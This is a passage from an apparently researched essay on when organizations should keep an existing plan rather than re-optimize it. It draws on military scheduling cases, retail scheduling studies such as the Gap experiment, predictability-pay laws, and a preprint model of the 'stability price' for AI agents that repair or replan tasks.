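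Brown and colleagues then minimized changes instead, while limiting the revision to the approved schedule's 570 transit hours. Swapping a patrol week for any other kind carried a penalty of 10 points, swapping maintenance for ordinary readiness carried a penalty of 1, and changes to the Sanibel's schedule carried none. The new revision had 11 major changes: five for the Sanibel and one for each of six other cutters. Solving for it took about a third as long as solving for the original schedule.

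Brown and colleagues do not report the transit hours of the schedule with 52 changes, so we don't know exactly how many hours stability added. The solver had shown that the approved schedule was within 3 percent of the best possible one on the old data, and in their experience minor data changes hardly affect the best score. If that held here, the stabler revision was at most about 3 percent worse than the unrestricted optimum. They also say that their problem has many good solutions.

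The schedulers do not seem to have minded schedules that were a few percent worse than the optimum. They found CutS schedules sound even when these were guaranteed only to be within 10 percent of it. For the winter quarter, the solver took less than four minutes to establish that guarantee and more than four hours to prove a schedule optimal.

Organizations had reason to prefer the stabler plan because revising a schedule creates work. Brown and colleagues write that a major revision of a published schedule can require more planning, negotiation and messages than the original did. The model's objective counts transit hours but not this work.

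By 1997 the district had used CutS for three years, and Brown and colleagues credit persistence with its success. Their explanation is hard to verify because they were also making other improvements to the model on the schedulers' advice. In 1996 they still doubted that the Coast Guard would keep using CutS, since schedulers changed posts quickly and the program had no graphical interface.

### Submarines in San Diego

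The second project concerns the US Navy's submarine base in San Diego. A submarine in port may need a particular berth to load weapons, or one beside the *tender*, a ship that carries out repairs. Moving it to another berth is hazardous, interrupts maintenance, and requires the crew to shut down and restart equipment. Officers met weekly to agree on a berthing plan, but requests and arrival dates kept changing afterwards.

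Brown, Cormican and colleagues (1997), in *Optimizing Submarine Berthing with a Persistence Incentive*, built a model that awards points for good berths, meaning those close to shore and directly at the pier. It subtracts 20 points for each unmet service request and 10 for each *berth shift*, a physical move between berths. To keep revisions small, they added a form of change penalty, in which a submarine earns full points for its berth in the approved plan but 70 percent of the points for any other berth.

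They tried this on a sample week with 17 submarines. After the plan was final, two submarines asked for pierside berths on extra days, and the tender stayed in port a day longer. The next table compares the two revisions. Each day that a submarine spends in a berth other than the approved one counts as one change.

| | Without the incentive | With the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the approved plan | 51 | 13 |
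| Points for good berths | 245 | 223 |
| Berth shifts | 5 | 6 |

The stabler plan scores 22 points, or 9 percent, lower for its berths. The full objective also subtracts 10 points for the additional berth shift. If both plans meet the same requests, the gap is 32 points, at least 13 percent of the better plan's score.

These points don't measure money or readiness. Brown and colleagues call the benefits and penalties "somewhat arbitrary" and consider any plan within 10 percent of the optimum quite acceptable. A 9 percent loss in berthing points is therefore about as large as the error they would have accepted from a solver that stopped early.

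Brown and colleagues wanted to protect the published plan because they feared that frequent disruptive revisions would make people distrust the planning process. Their motive was not to spare crews the danger and work of moving submarines, since the objective already penalized those moves and the stabler plan contains one more berth shift. They also point out that the 13 changes make sense to a reader, because most of them concern the submarines with new requests or those that had to make room for them, while the 51 changes seem arbitrary.

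The submarine study did not measure trust, and it does not report that the base used the model day to day. The Coast Guard case is better evidence that an organization preferred stable revisions in practice, although the submarine study has the better figures.

### Budgets, warehouses, cereal and helicopters

The other cases in *Optimization and Persistence* show how much the protected part of a plan can vary.

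| Case | What stays close to the earlier plan or target | How |
|---|---|---|
| Closing US Army bases | Each base's budget in each spending category | Clean-up costs fixed, large construction budgets within 10 percent, other budgets within wider ranges |
| Company distribution networks | Which plants and warehouses stay open | Managers fix some decisions and mark others as likely, and the solver tries their advice first |
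| Kellogg's weekly production | Most production and shipping in the coming week, and some later packaging | Frozen decisions |
| The US Army's helicopter fleet | Spending, average age of the fleet, total retirements to date | Penalties for missing targets |

Brown and colleagues do not report how much better an unrestricted plan would have scored in any of these four cases. Their article has a section called "Persistence Has Its Costs", but that section is about the effort of choosing targets and penalties.

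The army case shows that a plan may stay the same because the organization has no authority to change it. In 1995 Congress approved closing 28 bases and reorganizing 13 others. In an early version of the model, spending $100 million sooner increased savings by $233 million, and Congress agreed to bring the money forward. After Congress approved the yearly budgets, the army could move money between categories but not between years. In February 1996 the bases sent in new estimates that exceeded the budgets for the early years. The revised model had to keep every yearly total as approved, even if another shift between years would have saved as much as the first.

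Kellogg froze the coming week's plan because its plants had already arranged the ingredients and packaging. In its 18-month strategic plan, the optimizer moved production between months, plants and products whenever planners changed a few distant forecasts. Those forecasts were poor because sales promotions create spikes in demand whose size is hard to predict far ahead. The modelers solved this by letting the optimizer plan only five months at a time, and managers liked the result. The shorter view would have cost Kellogg money if the distant forecasts had been accurate, but ignoring poor forecasts may have saved money, as freezing can when demand is uncertain.

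SAILS, the program for distribution networks, had been in use for more than 20 years by companies that included about half of the Fortune 50. Brown and colleagues attribute its success largely to the features that let managers keep a new network close to the old one. Persistence also saved computing time here, because good advice from managers could make the program ten times as fast.

### Costs missing from the objective

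Organizations sometimes kept a plan because changing it had ordinary drawbacks that the modeler left out. The clearest examples involve commitments to other people. In a US Navy exercise in 2009, planners used an optimizer to schedule humanitarian and training missions off West Africa. When a supply ship broke down, the fleet commander allowed changes to the schedule but required one group of missions at sea to keep its dates because other nations were taking part in them (Salmerón, Kline and Densham, 2011, *Optimizing Schedules for Maritime Humanitarian Cooperative Engagements*). The objective included the value of the missions and the port fees, but not the burden a new date would place on those nations.

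*Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies, Duque and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction that Swiss International Air Lines makes today. The airline uses two optimizers that Google and Lufthansa developed together. The first repairs the schedule when disruptions occur during the day, and can delay or cancel flights. Its objective includes compensation required by regulation and an estimate of the bookings the airline will lose by inconveniencing passengers. The second runs overnight to improve the repaired schedule. It can reassign aircraft and crews, but it cannot cancel or retime flights, or cancel maintenance.

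The overnight optimizer does not change what passengers can see, but it can rearrange much of the rest. This still allows savings, because a recently maintained new aircraft can be up to 10 percent more fuel-efficient than older ones of the same type. Davies and colleagues report that the whole system has saved the airline 12 million euros, but they do not report what the ban on retiming flights costs.

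If a modeler can estimate the cost of a change, that cost belongs in the objective. Brown and Rosenthal (2008), in *Optimization Tradecraft*, give the example of choosing which facilities a company should operate. Textbook models include a fixed cost for every open facility. In practice, the company already has facilities that are open, idle or closed, and each switch between these states has its own cost. Once the model includes these switching costs, it will keep a facility open when closing it would cost more than it saves, without a special rule for stability.

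People also need time to check and approve changes, and the objective rarely includes that time. The Coast Guard's captains had reviewed the summer schedule before the Sanibel's dates changed, and a revision with 52 major changes would have given them much more to review than one with 11. The time this takes depends on the number of changes and hardly at all on how much they improve the score, so a penalty per change represents it fairly well.

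A more complicated reason is that the model can lack relevant facts. Brown and colleagues mention a manager who knows that severe weather will limit a plant's output next week, but the planning model doesn't account for weather. *APEX* (2026), a paper on production scheduling software, cites a manufacturer whose planning system updated once a day and lagged behind events. Employees repeatedly overrode its plans. In both examples, people had good reason to reject the optimizer's plan, but not necessarily to keep the previous one, which could be just as wrong about the weather.

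The old plan is worth preserving if people have already corrected it. The scheduler and captains slightly changed the Coast Guard schedule before approving it. An optimizer that starts from scratch may discard these corrections because the model contains no record of why people made them.

### Trust and control

Distrust is harder to classify. Brown and Rosenthal warn that clients will lose faith in a modeler who needlessly changes earlier advice. If two plans are almost equally good, switching from one to the other creates work and brings almost no benefit. A manager who sees several such switches has some reason to doubt the next one.

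*Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (Klee and Xia, 2025) shows that sales forecasts, which production plans depend on, can change even when the data do not. Klee and Xia, who work at Amazon Web Services, trained each forecasting model ten times on the same data and changed only the random seed, a number that sets the program's arbitrary choices. For single deep-learning models, the least stable tenth of forecasts had a standard deviation across the ten runs of at least 7 to 19 percent of the average, depending on the model and the data. For a combination of 12 models, this figure was below 5 percent. A planner would be right to ignore such revisions, because they contain no new information about customers.

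Klee and Xia also write that demand planners often value stability more than small gains in accuracy, and that unstable forecasts can make them lose trust. They present this as experience and did not test it.

Trust also depends on who has to answer for the plan. DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, recounts two years of introducing optimization at a large, unnamed manufacturer. The planners, who would be accountable for the results, hesitated when they saw the first optimal plan. One objected to a difficult changeover between products, another to relying on an unreliable supplier, and a third to breaking a promise to a sales director.

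DeJans then gave the planners several plans within a few percent of the optimum, and they chose the ones they believed the company could carry out. In one case, the third-best plan reduced the profit margin by 0.3 percent and avoided the difficult changeover. Managers knowingly accepted this small loss for practical reasons that the model had left out. The loss was not a cost of stability, because neither the third-best plan nor the optimal one was in force yet.

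Researchers often do not say which of these reasons they mean. *Learning to reoptimize* (2026), a study of production planning, cites "organizational issues" as the reason for limiting how many machine setups may change shortly after a disruption. That phrase could refer to a supplier's contract, the hours needed to check a new plan, or a manager who dislikes new plans. The limit would be reasonable in the first two cases and perhaps wasteful in the third.

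### When stability protects a poor plan

Some early writers thought that managers might gain more from consistent decisions than from supposedly optimal ones, at least where important costs are hard to measure. Brown and colleagues quote this view from 1963 and call their enthusiasm for it "guarded". They object that it can lead people to ignore optimization altogether.

DeJans once watched a planner spend 45 minutes making a plan satisfy a supplier's minimum order, although the contract had expired six months earlier. The planner had got into trouble over such a minimum before and did not want that to happen again. People at the company told DeJans that the model did not capture their situation and added constraints until its results matched their views, without openly rejecting it.

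To find out which constraints were worth keeping, he let the optimizer violate them for a penalty and showed the planners how much each one cost. A three-year-old minimum purchase volume was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars every planning cycle. The manager responsible for it had not known this and removed it the same afternoon. Other constraints reflected real limits and stayed in place.

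According to DeJans, the new process allowed the company to make over 40,000 more units a year and increased profit by almost $400 million. He now works for the optimization company Gurobi. Outsiders cannot check the figures because the manufacturer is unnamed. The figures also include the effects of faster planning and better coordination, so only an unknown part of the gain came from dropping old commitments.

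The Navy exercise is a measured example of a poor plan kept because it is convenient. In two scenarios, the ship had to leave its missions for 31 or 45 days to guard an oil platform. Missions worth 137 points remained on its schedule. Planners could keep the old dates and drop whatever the ship missed, continue in the old order after the interruption, or let the optimizer re-plan everything. The percentages in the next table are calculated from the points that Salmerón and colleagues report.

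| Plan after the interruption | Points, 31 days | Cost of stability | Points, 45 days | Cost of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-plan everything | 114 | – | 98 | – |
| Keep the old order | 94 | 18% | 73 | 26% |
| Keep the old dates | 65 | 43% | 50 | 49% |

Salmerón and colleagues expect planners under time pressure to be tempted by the two simple repairs because these can be worked out by hand. The exercise used invented data and subjective values for the missions. The free re-plan was also not required to keep any dates promised to host countries, so part of the difference might disappear in a real operation. Even so, saving a few hours of planning could hardly justify giving up almost half of the remaining value.

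Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether people edit a plan to correct it or to protect themselves. *Tradeoff-Aware Territory Design* (2026) describes an optimizer that assigns a company's customers to its salespeople. On past data, it improved on the plan experts drew up by hand. The gain was smaller in use because experts edited the optimizer's plan before the company adopted it. The paper attributes their edits to local business judgment that the model lacks. That may be right, but edits by salespeople who wanted to keep their best customers would have reduced the gain too.

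## What do schedule changes cost the people who work to them?

The earlier sections calculate losses by comparing the scores of two plans, assuming that people carry out both equally well. Lu, Du and Peng (2022), in *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity*, note that mathematical staffing models typically treat workers' productivity as constant, whatever their schedule. If people work more slowly or make more mistakes after a change, the re-optimized plan will perform worse than its score predicts, and the stabler plan's actual loss will be smaller than the calculated one.

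Suppose the re-optimized plan alters a share f of the work, and altered work takes s percent longer. The plan loses its advantage once

f × s > cost of stability

In the driver example, the full reshuffle gives everyone a new route, so f is 1. Keeping the old plan has a cost of stability of 1.3 percent. If unfamiliar streets add more than 1.3 percent, or about eight minutes, to each drive, the old plan is faster.

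### Servers and cashiers

Restaurants and supermarkets record who handled each transaction, so researchers can compare the same person's work under different schedules. INFORMS' *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue* describes a study by Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou of about 1.5 million transactions from 25 restaurants in 2016. According to Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*, the chain told servers their shifts a week ahead, but managers could adjust them later to match staffing to demand.

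When managers changed servers' hours during a shift, typically by asking them to stay longer, the servers' average bill fell by 4.4 percent. A couple of days' notice removed the average effect. But that average combines opposite results. According to Lu and colleagues' review of earlier research, short-notice shifts raised the productivity of the most able servers by 4.3 percent and lowered that of the least able by 1.9 percent. One possible reason is that some servers welcome the chance to earn more or to show motivation (University of Miami, 2020).

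The schedule change may not account for all of the 4.4 percent drop. Servers who stay late have already worked a full shift, so some of the drop could come from tiredness, and a long shift planned a week ahead might have a similar effect. Managers also extend shifts when the restaurant is busier or has fewer staff than they expected.

If the figure carries over to other work, a re-optimized roster that saves 1 percent would lose that advantage once it changed about 23 percent of the work on the day it was due. Making the same changes two days earlier might not reduce the saving at all. This supports weighting changes by how soon they take effect, with most of the weight on the last few hours.

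Lu and colleagues studied what they call *schedule consistency*, the degree to which a cashier's shifts fall at the same hours and on the same days as in the previous four weeks. For example, if a cashier worked on seven days in that period, and on five of them worked between 9 and 10 in the morning, the consistency for that hour is 5/7, or 71 percent. Inconsistency differs from schedule changes, because a roster can be inconsistent even if it never changes after the manager posts it. But the two are related. A scheduling program that starts from scratch every week will tend to produce inconsistent rosters, and a penalty for departing from last week's roster will make them more consistent.

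The data cover 126 cashiers at two stores of a grocery chain in the Pacific Northwest, who processed more than 1.2 million baskets in 2016 and 2017. The stores posted every roster with about the same notice, so differences in notice cannot explain the results. Speed means items scanned per second.

| Type of consistency | Average gain in speed, all cashiers | Average gain in speed, new hires |
|---|---|---|
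| Same hours of the day | 0.95% | 3.39% |
| Same days of the week | 1.63% | 7.93% |

Lu and colleagues suggest that regular hours help people sleep, form routines and arrange childcare, and that experienced cashiers have found ways to cope with irregular ones. Managers often give the most regular shifts to their longest-serving staff, who seem to need them least.

The study was observational, and managers may give better shifts to cashiers who are getting faster. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each cashier with the same cashier at other times and by accounting for recent changes in speed. They cannot rule out every other cause. A sick child, for instance, could slow a cashier down and lead to an unusual shift. Faster scanning saves the store money only when customers are waiting or when the store can manage with fewer cashiers.

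The gains of 1 or 2 percent for cashiers are about as large as the losses of 0.3 to 1.5 percent from a small change penalty in the simulated factory for concrete modules. The settings are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but their similar size means that a planner can't safely ignore execution.

### Twenty-eight Gap stores

The strongest causal evidence comes from a randomized experiment at Gap, an American clothing retailer, reported in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018). Before the experiment, Gap's operations staff calculated each store's labour budget from a sales forecast, and a program then assigned the budgeted hours to available employees. Managers could not copy one week's roster into the next without overriding the program, so the program had no equivalent of a penalty for changing the roster from week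 to week.

The experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Nineteen stores received a package of five measures and nine served as controls. The researchers assigned 25 of the stores at random. The other three had helped to develop the measures and stayed in the treatment group. The measures were:

- an app through which employees could swap shifts and managers could offer new ones
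- standard start and end times for shifts
- the same shifts for each employee from week to week, as far as possible
- a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-time employees
- extra paid staff at busy times, in 13 of the 19 stores

Managers in the treatment stores promised to carry out the measures as far as business allowed, and often overrode the program's rosters to do so.

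Williams and colleagues reported that median sales rose by 7 percent and sales per hour of labour by 5 percent, or $6.20 on an average of $125. They gave no margin of error for either figure. The later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good* by Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), put the rise in sales at 3.3 percent. Labour fell by 1.8 percent, and the two changes together raised productivity by 5.1 percent. These are *intent-to-treat* estimates, which count every store assigned to the measures, regardless of how many of them its manager adopted.

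Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* reports another estimate of the productivity gain, 16.4 percent, which accounts for how far stores adopted the measures. Equitable Growth and Gap both helped fund the research. The estimates range from 5 to 16 percent for productivity and from 3 to 7 percent for sales, depending heavily on the method of analysis. There were only nine control stores, so chance could also have affected the results considerably.

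### Did fewer changes cause the gain?

The five measures were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show their separate effects. It also cannot show the effect of longer notice, because the control stores had that too. Just before the experiment began, Gap told all its American stores to post rosters two weeks ahead and to stop using *on-call shifts*, tentative shifts that a manager could cancel a few hours before they started.

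The next table shows how much the rosters changed. A shift counts as changed if its actual start or end differed from the posted time by at least 15 minutes, whether the manager or the employee caused the difference.

| | Weeks with the measures | Weeks without |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts with a changed start | 18% | 17% |
| Shifts with a changed end | 34% | 40% |
| Shifts with any change | 41% | 46% |
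| Chance that two of an employee's shifts start in the same hour | 34% | 29% |
| Chance that two of an employee's shifts end in the same hour | 35% | 30% |

The weeks without the measures include early weeks in the treatment stores, so this comparison is not purely between randomized groups. But the two groups differed by a similar amount in the summer of 2016, when 38 percent of shifts were changed in treatment stores and 43 percent in control stores.

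Most of the productivity gain probably came from other parts of the package, because a reduction of five percentage points is small. If that reduction alone had raised productivity by 5.1 percent, each percentage point would have added about 1 percent, and preventing the remaining changes would add roughly another 40 percent, which is hard to believe.

The extra staff seem too few to explain most of the gain in revenue, which Williams and colleagues estimated at $2.9 million. Gap spent about $31,200 on them. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, this would buy 3,120 hours, which would bring in $390,000 at the stores' average sales per hour. The extra hours may have produced more sales than average, because the researchers placed them where stores were short of staff, but they would have had to produce more than seven times the average to account for the full gain.

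More regular shifts could have contributed, as they did for the cashiers, and so could experience. Overall staff turnover did not change, but the treatment stores kept more of their long-serving employees, who presumably sell more.

The fall in labour has two possible explanations. According to Equitable Growth, employees with regular shifts arrived late less often, so their colleagues did not have to stay on or skip breaks to cover for them. Williams and colleagues also point to the shift-swapping app, whose users worked about an hour less than scheduled in the weeks they used it. Employees overall worked about a quarter of an hour less per week than scheduled with the measures, and a few minutes more than scheduled without them. The difference is roughly 2 percent of a week of about 17 hours, enough to account for the whole fall in labour. Some of what the stores gained may therefore be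 pay that employees lost. About half of the part-time employees who answered the survey wanted more hours.

### What goes wrong after a late change?

Gap's store managers spoke to the researchers every two weeks, and their accounts suggest how changes lead to mistakes and wasted work. One manager said that when a promotion changed from 20 to 30 percent off, staff had about half an hour before opening to reprint and replace every sign, so restocking had to wait. Another expected a shipment of 250 boxes and received 11, which left shelves empty. A third used 70 hours of labour to prepare for a visit from senior executives, who never came.

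By contrast, managers thought employees on regular shifts made fewer errors. Employees who worked every Tuesday knew which signs to put up on Tuesdays, and employees could tell customers whether an item was in stock if they came in often. Managers also said employees found it easier to be on time when they could take the same bus every day. The researchers did not count errors, and the managers in treatment stores knew they were taking part in a test of stable schedules, so their impressions may be too favourable.

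Regular rosters also saved managers' time. At a medium-sized store, the time needed to prepare the roster fell from three or four hours to an hour and a half. The manager of a large store said it fell from three days to four hours. Gap did not usually track this time, and Williams and colleagues count it among the costs that scheduling programs leave out.

Many of the changes did not help the stores serve customers. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30 percent of the variation in weekly labour hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which altered promotions, shipments and visits after the stores had posted their rosters. Re-optimizing a roster can be worth the disruption when the cause is outside the company's control, such as a surge in demand. But if the company causes the change by moving a promotion from Friday to Wednesday, it may do better to leave the promotion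 where it was.

All of this evidence comes from restaurants and shops, while most of the measured losses from stability come from factories and transport. A machine operator who receives a new job sequence may lose less than a cashier who receives new working hours, because the operator still goes home at the same time. But an operator who sets up the wrong job can ruin a batch, so planners should distinguish changes to people's hours from changes to their tasks within those hours, and measure the effects of each.

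### Sleep, distress and staff turnover

Slow work and mistakes cost employers money, but schedule changes can also harm employees in ways that don't appear in the company's accounts. Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, surveyed people in service jobs whose employers match staffing closely to customer demand, asking how much notice they received and how much their hours varied from week to week. Lu and colleagues report in their review that the survey linked unstable schedules to outcomes including distress, poor rest and unhappiness. They add that unstable schedules were more strongly associated with poor health than low wages were.

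The survey reached people who named one of the 80 largest retailers as their employer on Facebook. After adjusting for demographic and job characteristics, the analysis found that workers whose employers had cancelled a shift were more likely to be in distress than workers whose employers had not (Equitable Growth, *New research shows links between the quality of U.S. retail workers' schedules*).

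This design can show that unstable schedules and distress occur together among otherwise similar retail workers, but not how much of the distress the schedules cause. People with few other options may end up in the least stable jobs and also be under strain for reasons the survey did not fully record, such as debt or illness. Distress can also affect how people remember their schedules, and workers who display their employer on Facebook may differ from those who do not.

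The Gap study gives some reason for caution about surveys of this kind. In both treatment and control stores, 70 percent of respondents agreed that they generally worked the same days each week. In company records, an employee's scheduled days had only about a 23 percent chance of being exactly the same in two different weeks. "Generally" is a looser standard than "exactly", but survey answers are clearly a rough substitute for schedule records.

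Harknett and Schneider (2020), in *Precarious Work Schedules And Population Health*, link unstable schedules to greater economic insecurity and work-home conflict, and through these to worse sleep and more distress. They also report that parents with unpredictable schedules have more complicated childcare arrangements and that their young children have more behavioural problems. Some of these effects would be expensive if anyone could price them, but none would appear in a retailer's scheduling objective unless they made employees slower or led them to quit.

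The evidence on quitting is mixed. Williams and colleagues cite a department store study by Kesavan and Kuhnen in which unstable schedules led more staff to leave, including highly productive ones. Kesavan and Kuhnen estimated that all staff turnover cost up to 20 percent of payroll, though only part of this would be due to schedules. In the Gap experiment, overall turnover did not fall. Williams and colleagues suggest that nine months may have been too short, but the measures also left rosters quite unstable, and two shifts in five still changed after the manager posted them.

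### Predictability pay

Some American governments now require employers to pay employees a premium, called *predictability pay*, for changing a posted shift after a deadline. San Francisco's rules took effect in October 2015 and apply to certain retail chains. According to Williams and colleagues, they require two weeks' notice of schedules and a premium for later changes. Employers must also give employees an honest estimate of their hours and offer extra work to existing part-time staff before hiring anyone new. Seattle, New York City, Emeryville in California, and Oregon have also passed scheduling laws. Notice periods, premiums and exceptions differ between these laws.

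A law of this kind gives a scheduling model a change penalty in dollars. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer owes $16, about an hour's pay, for each posted shift it changes with less than two weeks' notice. A shop has posted next week's roster when a new sales forecast arrives. Its scheduling program finds three possible rosters, whose costs include wages and expected lost sales.

| Roster | Cost without premiums | Shifts changed | Cost with premiums |
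|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the posted roster | $5,000 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Change two shifts | $4,940 | 2 | $4,972 |
| Re-optimize everything | $4,920 | 6 | $5,016 |

The law reduces the number of shifts the shop changes from six to two. The cost of stability, which excludes the premiums, is $20, or 0.4 percent. The shop would make the same choice for any premium between $5 and $30.

The modeler has to follow the law's definition of a change. When a shift passes from one employee to another, the usual count of altered 0-1 variables is two, but a law might require one premium, two or none. The premium generally applies to changes the employer makes, so a swap that two employees arrange themselves should carry no penalty. Changes made before the notice period begins also carry no penalty, so a program that minimizes cost will tend to make its changes just before then, much as an optimizer may rearrange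 the first day after a frozen horizon.

How employers respond to these laws is less clear. One small piece of evidence comes from Gap, which shortened its notice period from two weeks to ten days after the experiment but kept two weeks in the stores covered by San Francisco's law. The law evidently kept notice in those stores longer than Gap would have chosen, but this doesn't show that fewer shifts changed once schedules were posted. Longer notice does not guarantee that. Lu and colleagues mention a 2019 field experiment in which stores posted their schedules further ahead without making them more predictable.

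By February 2020, six cities and one state had scheduling laws, and Harknett and Schneider were still calling for research on whether such laws made schedules more stable or improved workers' health.

Even a well-enforced premium does not measure the harm of a change. Lawmakers set the amounts by what they thought fair and could get passed, with unions and other advocates for workers campaigning for the laws and many businesses opposing them. Under a single amount per shift, a parent who has to find a babysitter gets the same as a student who is glad of the extra hours. The amount is also the same for a change made twelve days ahead as for one made on the day, although among the restaurant servers only same-day changes reduced average sales. A shop that uses the premium alone as its change penalty will count the payroll cost correctly but leave out any sales it loses through last-minute changes.

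## When is it right to keep a plan that is no longer the best?

Changing a plan leads to premiums for changed shifts, slower work and time spent checking the new schedule. If a planner could combine these into one figure per change, they could calculate whether to keep the familiar plan or switch to a better one. Tewari does this calculation for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps, such as booking a trip. When an airline cancels one of the flights, the agent can repair the plan and keep what still works, start from scratch, or give up and pass the task to a person. A scheduler faces much the same choice after a breakdown.

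### The price of one change

The *stability price*, σ, is the value of avoiding one change to the plan. The next table lists the model's other quantities, with the values that Tewari uses in several of the paper's figures for a disruption that damages half the plan.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Actions left in the plan | 30 |
| d | Share of those actions that the disruption damages | 0.5 |
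| V | Value of the best new plan | 40 |
| Δ | How much less the repaired plan is worth | 2.83 |
| c_R | Cost of working out the repair | 2.61 |
| c_P | Cost of working out a new plan | 3 |
| δ_R | Changes that repair makes, divided by n | 0.125 |
| δ_P | Changes that replanning makes, divided by n | 0.8 |

The two options are then worth

repair: V − Δ − c_R − σ · n · δ_R

replan: V − c_P − σ · n · δ_P

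V cancels when we compare them, and repair is at least as good whenever

σ ≥ (Δ + c_R − c_P) / (n(δ_P − δ_R))

The numerator is the value the planner gives up by repairing the plan, and the denominator is the number of changes that repair avoids. With the values in the table, repair gives up 2.44 and makes 3.75 changes instead of 24, so the threshold is 2.44 / 20.25, or about 0.12 per change. The repaired plan is worth 7 percent less than the new one, but a planner should still keep it if avoiding a change is worth at least 0.3 percent of the new plan's value. If the numerator is negative, because making a new plan loses more value than it adds, repair is better even at a stability price of zero.

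When computing time is negligible, the threshold is the loss per avoided change. For the delivery firm, swapping two drivers instead of moving all three loses 0.1 hours and leaves one more driver's assignment unchanged, so the threshold is 0.1 hours, the same as with the change penalty. The penalty λ should therefore equal the stability price. In the module factory with a doubled wait, the smallest penalty added about one minute to the makespan per avoided change, so a manager who would accept a longer delay than that for each change avoided should have used it.

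Tewari's paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that the firm may hold investments the subject could affect. A separate program tested the results on thousands of random cases and found no violations. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but Tewari did not fit any of the numbers to data, so the 0.12 is only an illustration.

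### How much damage is too much?

As damage to a plan grows, repairing it takes more computation and leaves a worse plan, so for each weight placed on stability there is a level of damage above which replanning is better. The levels below use the same baseline.

| Stability price σ | Repair if the damage is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.67 or more | Any level |

The last row shows the lock-in described earlier. With a penalty of 0.67, repair still scores higher than replanning even if the disruption destroys the whole plan and the repaired plan is worth 20 percent less than a new one.

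The damage includes every action that depends on a broken one, directly or through other actions. Tewari shows that if one action in a plan of n actions breaks at random, the planner has to recheck 1 + R/n actions on average, where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other. If 30 actions form a single chain, R is 435 and the average is 15.5. If they form five separate chains of six, R is 75 and the average is 3.5.

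The number of actions a break damages can decide whether to repair the plan or replan. With no penalty for changing the plan, repair is better if the break damages at most nine of the 30 actions. In the single chain, that is true only for breaks in the last nine actions, and any earlier break calls for a new plan. In the five short chains, no single break can damage more than six actions, so repair is always better. These counts are worst cases. If a train can get the traveller to the same city by the same time as the cancelled flight, nothing later in the trip has to change.

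Sometimes the agent should hand the task to a person instead of repairing the plan or making a new one. Suppose the stability price is 0.4 and the disruption damages 80 percent of the plan. A new plan then has a net value of 27.4 and a repaired one 27.3, so handing the task over is better if doing so is worth 30, as in one of Tewari's figures.

### If a new plan costs nothing

A planner might keep a damaged plan to save the work of making another, but that reason weakens as planning takes less work. If the new plan in the example takes no work to make, repair gives up 5.44 instead of 2.44, and the threshold rises from 0.12 to about 0.27 per change. If the stability price is also zero, the best policy is to replan after every disturbance. Tewari concludes that once planning takes no work, the only reason to keep a worse plan is that others rely on it, and credits Cushing and Kambhampati with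 an informal version of this argument in 2005.

Tewari has language models in mind, but many scheduling departments are already close to this point. In the module factory, the solver re-planned 1,100 operations in 30 seconds. The work that follows, such as approving the new schedule and telling everyone about it, still takes a lot of effort. Some of that work is the same for one change as for fifty. Tewari notes that this fixed work is a reason to leave the plan alone, but not a reason to choose repair over replanning, because both produce a revised plan that someone has to approve.

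The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that replanning always finds the best plan available after the disruption, whose value is V. In the earlier example of a factory with poor forecasts, nobody relied on the old plan and replanning was free, but keeping the old plan was still cheaper because the optimizer treated the forecasts as certain. A planner who discounted the forecasts properly would not need to keep the old plan to guard against their errors.

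The other assumption, that a change burdens only people other than the planner, is unnecessary. A driver who plans her own deliveries and works alone may still lose time on unfamiliar streets. If she added that time to the objective, the new route might no longer look better. Whether or not she does, the algebra requires only that each change carry some penalty, whoever bears it.

### When to wait, and when to start again

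The stability price is usually a one-off cost, while a worse plan loses something every day that it stays in use. Suppose that a driver who changes routes loses one hour in total while learning the new one. After the roadworks, the swap saves the delivery firm 0.3 hours a day and costs two hours. The full reshuffle saves 0.4 hours a day and costs three. If the firm will draw up new routes anyway when the roadworks end, it should keep the old plan for roadworks of up to six days, make the swap if they last between seven and ten, and move all three drivers if they last longer. (At exactly ten days the swap and the reshuffle tie.)

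Tewari models this with a plan that fits the world less well after each disturbance and costs more to run as the mismatch grows. In every period the agent can carry on, repair, replan or give up. If every revision has some cost, the agent should tolerate a small mismatch, even though it would never choose the current plan if it were starting afresh. If the cost of mismatch also rises at least as fast as the cost of repair, there is a single threshold at which the agent should act.

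In 22 of 25 random versions of the model, frequent disruptions made it better to wait longer before repairing the plan, because the next disruption would soon spoil the repaired plan too. Tewari did not prove this in general, but it is consistent with the results from the chemical plants described earlier, where rebuilding the schedule more often did not always reduce the cost.

The losses from repairs can also build up. Tewari assumes that each repair leaves the plan a little less efficient than a fresh one, and calls the total loss *patch debt*. Suppose each repair makes the delivery routes 0.05 hours a day slower, and a fresh plan takes three hours longer to introduce than another repair but will last 20 days. Each repair then adds one hour of delivery time over those 20 days. If the plan has already been repaired once, another repair brings the total to two hours, which is less than the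 three for a fresh plan, so the firm should repair it again. If it has been repaired three times, another repair brings the total to four hours, and the firm should switch to a fresh plan. If the debt levels off below the extra time needed to introduce a new plan, repairing the old one indefinitely can be the best policy.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that debt only grows. A repair that also tidies up earlier repairs reduces the debt, and Tewari acknowledges that the result may not hold in that case.

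### What survives a repair

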